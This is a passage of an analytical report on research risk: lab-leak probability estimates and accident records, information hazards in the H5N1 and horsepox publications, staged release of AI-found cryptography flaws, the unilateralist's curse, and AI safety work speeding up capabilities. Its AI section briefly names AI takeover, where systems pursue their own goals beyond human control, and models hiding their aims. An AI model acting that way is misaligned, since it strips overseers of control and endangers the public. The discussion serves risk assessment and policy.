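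More years of safe operation would reduce the uncertainty very slowly. Fouchier noted that a decade of transmission studies had passed without a recorded infection. If six laboratories did that work, the record covers 60 laboratory-years, enough to rule out only infection rates above about 5% per laboratory per year. Strong evidence against a rate of 0.2% would take roughly 1,500 laboratory-years without an infection, or 250 years for six laboratories. To reduce the uncertainty faster, Ord and colleagues suggest finding a second argument for safety that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Better evidence on how often exposures go unnoticed would help more than adding another safeguard to the same chain of multiplied probabilities.

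### Later estimates

The later estimates differ much less. In 2016 the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific completed an assessment for the US government. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, the firm expected an accidental infection at a US influenza or coronavirus laboratory once every 3 to 8.5 years, and about a 1 in 250 chance that each infection would lead to a pandemic. These figures imply one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years, or a risk of 0.05% to 0.13% a year from all such US laboratories.

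In a 2019 article, Klotz counted at least 14 laboratories, mostly in Asia, making or studying bird flu viruses that can spread between mammals. He estimated a 16% chance of a release within five years and about a 15% chance that a release would start a pandemic. Undark reports his combined estimate as 2.37% over five years. That is about 0.5% a year for the whole group and 0.03% a year for each laboratory, which is within the range Lipsitch and Inglesby gave in 2014. Klotz's annual figure is 4 to 10 times Gryphon's, but the two cover different laboratories.

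The estimates share methods and sometimes data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's co-founder, told Undark that his team had explained in its report why estimating absolute risk was a bad idea. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who advised the US government on the review, called the team's work conscientious but said its result was essentially impossible to audit.

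The Center for Global Development estimates that natural respiratory pandemics will kill 2.5 million people a year on average, with huge variation from year to year. If a laboratory pandemic killed 17 million people, Gryphon's rate would add 8,000 to 22,000 expected deaths a year, less than 1% of the natural toll. If it killed 1.6 billion, the same rate would add about 750,000 to 2.1 million a year, which is comparable to the natural toll. The fatality rate of the virus that escapes could therefore determine whether this research adds noticeably to the danger from natural pandemics.

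### What the accident records contain

Reviews since 2021 have added many accidents to the known record. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found reports of 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes from laboratories. Procedural errors caused 69% of the infections. A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, covers 2000 to 2024 and counts 712 human cases. The totals probably depend heavily on how reviewers search, since three more years cannot explain such an increase.

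Many accidents never reach the scientific literature. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, collected 71 incidents from news stories, government documents, books and journals. An earlier review of medical papers had found only three of them. Manheim and Lewis write that accidents go unreported because workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing funds, and governments want to protect their reputations. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. Any accident rate calculated from published reports is therefore a lower bound.

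The records also provide little direct evidence about pandemics, because most infections involve germs that could not cause one. Of the 309 people in the review by Blacksell and colleagues, half had caught a common strain of *Salmonella*, many of them in teaching and clinical laboratories, and only one had influenza. *Salmonella* and *E. coli* accounted for six of the nine infections in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, the US records from 2004 to 2010 contain 639 reports of releases and 11 infections, but no deaths and no spread to other people.

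The Soviet biological weapons programme shows why a history of many accidents and few pandemics should not reassure anyone. Reflective Disequilibrium estimates that the programme involved between 200,000 and a million person-years of work, which implies 2,000 to 10,000 infections at the NIAID infection rate. Yet almost none of the agents could spread from person to person for long, and the main exception, smallpox, had a vaccine. If a programme with that accident rate had worked on a contagious and deadly new virus, an escape would have been likely within decades. Laboratories that try to make a virus more transmissible work on this kind of agent, which is missing from most of the accident record.

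### Accidents by size

The accidents below come from the lists by Manheim and Lewis and by Reflective Disequilibrium. Two of the larger ones, the Aral Sea and Sverdlovsk outbreaks, started in weapons programmes rather than civilian research.

| Accident | People infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2003: SARS | 1 | 0 |
| Vector institute, Russia, 2004: Ebola, from a needle | 1 | 1 |
| Aral Sea, 1971: smallpox, from an open-air weapons test | 10 | 3 |
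| Beijing, 2004: SARS | 8 to 13 | 1 |
| Britain, 1963–1978: three smallpox escapes combined | At least 80 | 3 |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979: anthrax | Unknown | Between 60 and over 100 |
| Worldwide, 1977: H1N1 influenza (origin disputed) | Millions | Estimates vary widely |

SARS escapes show how much outcomes can vary for a single virus. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts six, one each in Singapore and Taiwan and four from the same laboratory in China. Most did not spread beyond the infected worker. In Beijing the virus passed to other people, and the mother of one researcher died.

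The 1977 influenza is at least 10,000 times larger than anything else in the table, so the average size depends almost entirely on whether it belongs there. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes it to an accidental release, but Fouchier had argued in 2015 that nobody knows what happened. He thought it wrong to infer an escape from a modern high-containment laboratory, because researchers at the time worked with little containment and tested live influenza strains on volunteers. According to the virologist's blog virology.ws, the strain probably did come from a laboratory, but a vaccine trial is as likely an explanation as an accident.

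For a funder, a vaccine trial that started a pandemic would be a research harm too. The dispute matters for estimating how often viruses escape from modern laboratories, because a trial would have bypassed containment. It matters less for whether research has ever caused millions of infections, which it probably has.

### How heavy the tail is

Chen and Wang survey the tail exponents that researchers have measured for many kinds of loss.

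| Kind of loss | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|
| Deaths in pandemics | Below 1 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Some wind catastrophes | About 0.7 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | About 0.85 |
| Detected fraud in firms | 0.65 |

All of these exponents are below 1, where spreading a fixed stake raises the chance of a large loss. But the survey includes no exponent for research accidents, and nobody appears to have estimated one. A funder who uses one of these figures is assuming that laboratory accidents behave like another kind of disaster.

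Nuclear accidents seem the closest match to laboratory accidents, since they also involve failures in complicated, heavily regulated facilities. But the damage from a reactor accident spreads outwards from one place, while a virus multiplies in the people it infects. The pandemic figure covers the right kind of harm, but it comes almost entirely from natural epidemics, and Corral's reanalysis did not rule out a lighter tail.

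The Hill estimator, the usual way to measure an exponent, needs more data than laboratories have produced. An analyst takes the k largest losses, averages how far their logarithms lie above the logarithm of the smallest of the k, and divides 1 by the result. Chen and Wang suggest setting k to roughly 1% to 5% of the data, which would be at most three or four of the 71 incidents that Manheim and Lewis collected. The estimate can also be misleading when the tail is not close to an exact power law, and for some data it never stabilizes as k changes.

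An estimate of α from the accidents above would be fragile. If the five largest infected a million, 100, 80, 13 and 10 people, using a low figure for 1977 and counting the British smallpox escapes as one event, the Hill estimate of α is 0.31. Leaving out the 1977 influenza raises it to 0.86, with a standard error of about 0.4, so the true exponent could easily be above 1. Neither estimate is fit for use, because the list is incomplete and large accidents are more likely than small ones to appear on it, which makes the tail look heavier than it is.

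A power law may also be the wrong shape for a virus that spreads well. Once such a virus infects someone outside the laboratory, the outbreak tends either to die out after a few cases or to spread through much of the world. In Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, a pandemic kills at least 17 million people and a failed escape kills hardly anyone, with few outcomes in between. A Pareto distribution would put many accidents in that gap. If outbreaks do split this way, the risk of an accident that kills at least a million people depends on how often workers become infected and how often an infection leads to a pandemic, not on α.

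For contagious viruses, the missing exponent therefore matters less than the missing accident rates. It would matter more for agents such as anthrax, which may do less harm when the project is smaller. But the worst anthrax accident on record killed about a hundred people, and an accident would have to be 10,000 times worse to count as severe harm here.

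## Dangerous publications and many independent decisions

A dangerous publication does harm only if a reader acts on it, whereas a virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread on its own. Vaccines, policing or checks on who buys synthetic DNA can still prevent the harm after publication. But nobody can take back information that thousands of people have copied, and its potential harm doesn't depend on what the research cost. Severe harm again means more than a million deaths.

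Because publication is permanent, its risk keeps accumulating. Suppose a published method carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone uses it to cause severe harm. Over 50 years the chance is 4.9%, compared with 0.5% for a laboratory that has the same annual risk but closes after five years. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) adds that information can become more hazardous over time, for example if the techniques a misuser needs get cheaper. If the annual risk doubled every ten years, the 50-year risk would be 27%. Better vaccines would lower the annual risk.

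### How true information causes harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be a hazard. So can a bare idea, because a capable developer who learns that something is possible also learns that the effort is worthwhile.

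Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which someone points out a danger that was already public. An attacker has many options to consider, and a public warning can narrow the search. Lewis and colleagues cite a report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. Trying to suppress an idea can have the same effect, because it suggests that the idea is valuable.

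These arguments do not justify secrecy in general. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of knowledge may be much larger than the harms. He also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

Information hazards can also combine across projects. Lewis and colleagues note that many kinds of misuse require several pieces of information, and that each piece is less dangerous when more of the others are unknown. Suppose a misuser needs four results, and four funders each pay for one of them. Nearly all of the immediate risk comes with the fourth publication. Each funder could judge its own project acceptable, even though the four projects together could make severe harm possible.

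### The ferret papers of 2011 and 2012

Fouchier announced his team's ferret results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he described the altered H5N1 virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other team, which had used a different type of experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research that could be misused, to review both papers.

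In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the benefits for science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* says the board could only advise, since it had no legal authority over publication.

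The board changed its advice within four months. The researchers presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 and then revised their papers. In late March the board recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, by a unanimous vote, and publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications, by a vote of 12 to 6. The US health secretary agreed in April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, and both papers came out later that year.

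NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains why the board's members disagreed about Fouchier's paper. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the paper would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term. The minority thought the viruses appeared as dangerous as the original strain. The majority also expected health officials to use the list of mutations to spot threatening strains in birds and choose vaccines. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, and that watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones.

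All 18 members had read the same manuscripts and questioned the same authors, yet a third of them disagreed with the rest about whether the paper was dangerous. Expert review reduces errors of judgement, but a single expert can still get such a question wrong.

Leaving out details would have kept the data secret but not the idea, because Fouchier had already announced that the virus could spread between mammals. The board also said a system was urgently needed to give sensitive findings only to people with a legitimate use for them. Without one, the journals had little choice but to tell everyone or nobody. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt at secrecy can make things worse, because bad actors can learn from the public argument which approaches experts fear most.

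### The horsepox paper

The Canadian team that rebuilt horsepox, reportedly for about $100,000, published its method in January 2018. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, describes the funding as modest and says it came from Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which wanted to turn horsepox into a smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not a significant disease in people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed about 30% of those it infected before vaccination eradicated it.

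Noyce and Evans (2018), who did the horsepox experiments, accept in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that any method for assembling horsepox could also produce smallpox. The dispute is about how much the paper reporting those experiments added to what people could already do. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that it made smallpox technically easier to produce and that its benefits did not justify this. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, sees no major change in the likelihood that smallpox will return. Thiel had handled the paper as its academic editor, so he was also defending his own decision.

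The evidence better supports Inglesby on what was new. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that synthesising viruses of this family had seemed infeasible, and that many molecular biologists could carry out the published protocol. The same review reports that the paper prompted the US government and DNA manufacturers to consider stronger checks on orders, which counts in its favour. But the researchers could have given that warning privately.

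Even a tiny increase in risk can outweigh a small benefit. If the paper raised the chance of a smallpox release by one in a million, and a release would kill 10 million people, expected deaths would rise by ten. The vaccine project would have to save at least ten lives to justify publication, and Koblentz found the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case weaker. But nobody can measure the actual increase in risk. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018) treats horsepox as an example of how hard it is to forecast a discovery's consequences.

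### A staged release in cryptography

On 16 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers results that one of its AI models had found. One was a new way for a future quantum computer to attack encryption standards designed to resist such machines. Anthropic published the results two weeks later. On the same day the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel that included people who had seen the results early, published an assessment.

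CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack does not threaten the current standards in practice. Even against their weakest versions, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, vastly more than earlier attacks that were already impractical. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack, and it advised organisations to build systems that can quickly switch encryption schemes. Broken encryption would not by itself kill a million people, so the case is useful mainly for how the release worked.

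Rumours spread even though the results were reviewed in private. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of them, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption. One cryptographer posted that he had seen a "very significant" result. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, argues that announcing the review panel fed the speculation because people took it as a sign of catastrophe. The rumours did little damage because the attack was impractical. If it had been practical, attackers would have had up to two weeks of hints about where to look before most users could have replaced the affected encryption.

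The company had staged an earlier release in July 2026, after its AI found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the company coordinated with HAWK's developers and shared advance copies with government and industry. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the findings affected no system in use, which lowered the stakes.

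Officials have so far kept the details of a separate discovery secret. On 2 December US agencies said that AI companies had told them of weaknesses in encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A British official confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Such a warning gives defenders a reason to hurry, but attackers also learn from it that there is something to find.

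Another drawback of private review is that everyone who sees a dangerous result can release it. If twenty people receive a draft and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%.

### When any one of several people can act

Leaks are one case of a wider problem. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group in which each person can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the world, but each relies on an independent and imperfect estimate of the action's overall effect. An action that would do more harm than good still goes ahead if just one person is optimistic enough about it, and this becomes more likely as the group grows.

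Suppose five funders independently consider the same dangerous project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. All five reject it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so at least one funds it 41% of the time. If they vote and accept the majority's decision, the project goes ahead only when at least three of them make the mistake, which happens 0.9% of the time.

| Independent funders | At least one wrongly approves | A majority wrongly approves |
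|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |

The model in *The Unilateralist's Curse* derives the chance of a mistake from the project's true value, V, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and F(d) is the probability that the error is at most d. One person correctly rejects a harmful project with probability F(−V), so the chance that at least one of N people approves it is

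1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, a single funder approves the project 16% of the time, and at least one of five approves it 58% of the time. Requiring a majority vote lowers the chance of approval to 3%. Averaging the five estimates lowers it to 1.3%, because the average also reflects how strongly each funder objects.

The number of funders can therefore change the combined risk from the same proposals. Take a hundred dangerous proposals, each with a 1% chance of causing severe harm if it goes ahead. A single funder that mistakenly approves 10% of them would fund about ten, giving a 9.5% chance of at least one disaster. Five such funders deciding separately would fund about 41 in total, raising the chance to 34%. If the five decided by majority vote, they would fund about one, and the chance would be below 1%.

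These figures assume that the funders make mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same adviser, they approve or reject together, and the dangerous project goes ahead 10% of the time whether they vote or not. If they follow the adviser half the time and judge independently otherwise, the chance is about 26% if any one of them can fund the project alone and 5% if they vote. Shared opinions weaken the curse but also reduce the benefit of voting.

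### Which dangerous projects get through

When any one of several funders can approve a project, the dangerous projects that get funded are disproportionately those whose danger is hard to spot. Suppose five funders independently review 200 dangerous proposals. In 100 of them the danger is obvious, and each funder has a 1% chance of missing it. In the other 100 the danger is subtle, and the chance is 20%. If one approval is enough, about 5 of the obvious cases and 67 of the subtle ones go ahead, so subtle cases make up half of the dangerous proposals but 93% of the dangerous projects funded.

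The same selection affects judgements about a single project. Even if five funders are each unbiased, the most optimistic of their estimates is on average about 1.2 standard deviations too optimistic. Auction theorists call the equivalent problem the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. A funder who approves a project that everyone else has rejected should expect it to be more dangerous than it looked.

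Experienced bidders bid less than their own estimate of an item's value because the highest estimate is likely to be too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate a similar correction for people who can each act alone, assuming that the true values of projects vary around zero by as much as the estimates err. Someone deciding alone should then act on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four people, at least 1. People can apply this correction without communicating, but they must know how many others could act and how large the errors are.

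Sharing information would be better, but this may be impossible for a dangerous result, because the dispute can be over whether to share the information at all. Bostrom and colleagues therefore also suggest deferring to a vote or to an existing institution, while remaining free to disagree with the decision. National rules only partly solve the problem, because the country that judges the research most favourably may allow it. The H5N1 research took place in the Netherlands and the United States, so neither country could have stopped both projects by law.

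### Whether acting alone has mostly been good

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. Many advances came from people who defied the majority, and the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They suggest that pressure to conform may have been so strong that the unilateralist's curse, by encouraging people to act alone, brought the amount of defiance closer to the right level. Alternatively, they suggest, humanity may have been lucky. If the outcomes were correlated, centuries of defiant science amount to one large gamble, and its success is weak evidence that the gamble was wise.

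Correcting only for the curse could make things worse if pressure to conform is still strong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that this pressure remains strong, because dissenters still lose funding and promotions and sometimes go to prison. Its examples of beneficial defiance include the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. The essay accepts the need for caution in fields such as weapons technology, but says that people there already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals play at most a minor role.

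The H5N1 case is evidence against that last claim. Fouchier and Kawaoka were well-meaning scientists, and a board of experts could not agree on how dangerous one of the papers was. Bostrom and colleagues also think modern science, which rewards originality, may no longer have much bias against acting alone.

Voting can also block valuable ideas that are unfashionable. Suppose a valuable project looks poor to most experts, so that each of five funders has a 40% chance of approving it. It gets funded 92% of the time if any one of them can fund it alone, but only 32% of the time if they decide by majority vote. A rule that lets any one funder block a project creates the reverse of the curse, because too many good projects are stopped. If each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they block 41% of good projects. The case for a vote is therefore strongest where a mistake could kill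 millions, and weak for ordinary research, where the worst result is usually a wasted grant.

The result of a vote also depends on who takes part. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them would probably have voted against the leak, but much of the public might have voted for it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that counting a wider group could avoid the conclusion that Ellsberg should have kept quiet. For dangerous research, a wider vote might lead to more caution, since a pandemic would mostly kill people who had no say in funding or publishing the work.

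In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks that institutions often keep the curse under control. For example, he thinks a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and expects future AI to combine all three. He also cites the influenza experiments, where researchers relied on safety reviews that suited ordinary science.

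Armstrong's argument applies well to early research on a dangerous subject, provided that someone can still halt it, as a drug company can stop development after a bad trial. It applies poorly to publication, because a journal cannot stop readers from using a paper it has published.

### What secrecy costs

Withholding information can increase danger. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it as a weapon. Lewis and colleagues point out that this limited the number of teams able to work on a treatment. Secrecy also delayed the discovery that the danger was much smaller than it seemed, because other laboratories found that an existing antitoxin worked only after they received the bacteria.

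A result about mousepox is harder to judge. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. This raised the worry that someone might alter smallpox in a similar way. Some experts thought publication was useful because it showed that vaccines might not be enough and encouraged work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues set a higher bar for publishing the mousepox result than for the botulinum one, because a toxin is hard to spread widely but a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation.

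### Results that others would find anyway

Researchers often defend a dangerous publication by saying that somebody else would soon have produced the same result. If so, the publication adds only the risk during the years before that would have happened. With an annual misuse risk of one in a thousand, publishing five years early adds about 0.5 percentage points, compared with a cumulative risk of 4.9% over 50 years.

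But the benefits also last only five years, so early rediscovery usually makes a publication matter less but doesn't make a bad decision good. It can change the decision if misusers would find the result themselves and defenders would not. Lewis and colleagues think sharing an easily found result is reasonable when the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, since they probably know it already. If the likely misusers are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy result can be risky, because most of them would not have found it themselves.

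Other researchers might find the same result and choose not to publish it. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who destroyed their virus stocks after a surprising and potentially dangerous result. If several laboratories independently make such a discovery and each publishes because it expects another to do so, that expectation comes true even if all of them would have preferred that nobody publish.

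A delay is also worth more when defenders can use it. Drug developers can work on treatments and DNA suppliers can tighten their checks before a method becomes public. One commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* says that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, someone else would have invented it slightly later. The commenter thinks this offers little reassurance about technologies that could either end civilisation or make it safe, because their effects go beyond when something is invented.

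## AI safety research that speeds up AI capabilities

Capabilities spillover occurs when research meant to make AI safer also speeds up AI progress. Unlike a published virus recipe, which does harm only if somebody misuses it, spillover can do harm through ordinary commercial demand and competition. Severe harm again means more than a million deaths. The main danger is an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them.

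### How a safety method can bring danger closer

Suppose researchers find a way to make an AI system follow instructions more reliably. The system becomes more useful, so its developer earns more, attracts more investment and trains a larger system sooner. Competitors copy the method and spend more to keep up. Dangerous capabilities then arrive earlier, and people working on defences have less time.

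Safety research can also speed up progress by producing general knowledge about AI. One example is research that tries to predict which abilities will emerge as models grow. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about research priorities, and one respondent worried that this work could enable advances that cancel its safety benefits.

Safety researchers increasingly use AI systems in their own work, and faster progress also gives them less time with each generation of those systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to use systems at any given level.

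Safety research can raise risk even without speeding up capabilities, by making a dangerous system seem safe enough to release. Suppose a company will release a system if it estimates the chance of catastrophe is below 5%, although a limit of 0.1% would be better for everyone else. If safety research lowers the chance from 10% to 4%, the company releases the system, and the risk to the public rises from zero to 4%. If the company would have released it anyway, the same research cuts the risk from 10% to 4%. The case for safety research is therefore stronger when developers would release their systems regardless.

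### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most debated case. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023) that most researchers he had talked to before that work thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could work so that people would move on to its deeper problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same components.

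Critics said Christiano's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had made AI more profitable and so brought its dangers closer. Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He guessed that his work at OpenAI, including early language model training, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

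He also argued that holding RLHF back would have made later progress more abrupt, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to invest when they discovered their mistake. He preferred that training the first transformative systems cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, since companies that already spend heavily have less room to scale up suddenly.

Oliver Habryka disagreed in the replies. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, and thought RLHF was responsible for most of its success. He doubted that the method was inevitable, because no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF training between OpenAI's releases of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano thought the free, convenient chat interface mattered much more than RLHF.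 He thought the public had not noticed how good language models already were, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

The two then estimated how much sooner the extra investment would bring artificial general intelligence. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring it forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. His overall estimate for the ChatGPT release was one to four weeks, the lower of the two estimates mentioned at the start. Habryka thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment because more of it went directly towards general intelligence.

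Later evidence partly supported Habryka. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. A commenter also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023 and which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. If that guess is right, the next best method had produced a much worse product. OpenAI's models allowed a cleaner comparison, since one had learned from highly rated examples and its successor from RLHF. Christiano considered the difference between them modest, and the two may also have learned from different data.

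Another reply held that Christiano's work was neutral if others would have done the same, and harmful if they would not have. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. If RLHF was inevitable, both the speed-up and the head start for alignment research were small. The disagreement is therefore about which was larger, and nobody has measured either.

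### What a lost week costs

Christiano has since become much more worried about the pace of AI. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. By November his one-year estimate had risen to about 10%. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano gave roughly even odds of a takeover within three years if development continues as fast as possible.

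He made that forecast at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards a system for getting a high score rather than for wanting to help. This fits the 2023 essay, in which Christiano expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble.

Christiano's advice to AI companies is stricter than anything in that essay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he wants them to stop improving training algorithms that spread easily or that a rival could steal. He thinks the companies would need months, possibly a year, to fix their security. He did not single out safety research, but an alignment method that also makes training more efficient is an algorithm of this kind.

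As a rough calculation, suppose another year of preparation would cut the risk of takeover from 10% to 5%, with every week contributing equally. A speed-up now that removes one week of preparation would add about 0.1 percentage points of risk, or about a million expected deaths if a takeover would kill a billion people. Losing eight to sixteen weeks, the higher estimate for ChatGPT, would add 0.8 to 1.5 points.

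But the harm depends on which week is lost. If ChatGPT and everything after it came a week early, the world lost a week from the years before ChatGPT, when few people worked on AI risk. Christiano argued in 2023 that, for this reason, bringing such a moment forward by a week was not a major harm. A method that shortens the final stretch before dangerous AI removes a week when far more people, with better tools, are working on safety. A funder should therefore worry more about spillover from a project today than from the same project in 2018.

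### Interpretability and safety benchmarks

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models, partly to catch systems that are hiding their aims. Their findings could also help developers see why a model makes mistakes and how to build a better one. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued in 2023 against a single rule for publishing this work, because some findings help safety far more than capabilities and others do not. They suggested showing the riskier findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. Some of the largest interpretability teams work at companies that build advanced AI, so sharing a finding privately would not always keep it from capability developers.

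Safety research has probably done little to speed up AI capabilities so far. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research* found few cases in which interpretability outperformed methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Developers have little reason to adopt a technique that doesn't yet beat simpler ones. The same call asked for work on steering models and drawing out their hidden abilities, which would be commercially useful if it succeeded.

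In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring how safety and capabilities overlap. They scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined the results into one number for general capability, which captured about 71% of the variation among the models. They then checked whether more capable models also did better on tests the field uses to measure safety, and found that they did on two tests of how well a model's answers match human preferences.

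| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two US college entrance exams, maths scores | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench (AI judges rate a model's conversations) and general capability | 78.7% |
| Two capability tests, on average | 67.5% |
| Chatbot Arena (people vote between two models' answers) and general capability | 62.1% |

Scores on the preference tests correlated with general capability about as closely as scores on capability tests correlate with one another. Some of the best models without chat training even beat many chat models on MT-Bench. Ren and colleagues warn that a company could make a model bigger and present the higher score as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They also found it hard to predict which tests would overlap with capability, and recommend that designers of safety tests publish each test's correlation with capability.

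These figures show that more capable models score better on some safety tests. They don't measure spillover, which is when research aimed at safety makes models more capable. Scores on a test can correlate closely with capability even if safety research has never sped up capabilities. Spillover can also happen without that correlation, since a method that improves an uncorrelated safety score may still make a product easier to sell.

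The study's data are also old. Its models include Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are far behind current systems. No one appears to have repeated the study with models from 2025 or 2026, or to have measured spillover directly in those years, for example by comparing developers' progress before and after they adopted a safety method.

Recent work on the question is theoretical. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models a fund that taxes deals between AI companies and spends the money on alignment. A share ρ of the funded work ends up advancing capabilities, so each dollar speeds up safety learning in proportion to 1 − ρ and the race in proportion to ρ. Both effects grow with the money spent, so a bigger fund cannot make up for a high ρ, and above a critical value of ρ, extra money makes things worse. Kapelko argues that the problem for a new fund is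 finding projects that do not accelerate the race, more than finding money.

Kapelko takes ρ from the kind of correlation that Ren and colleagues calculated. This is a weak point, because a correlation between test scores doesn't measure the share of a grant that leaks. The conclusion about scale doesn't depend on that choice. As in the earlier result for harms that can happen again, adding projects of the same kind makes the total larger but never changes its sign.

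### Whether a few projects supply most of the push

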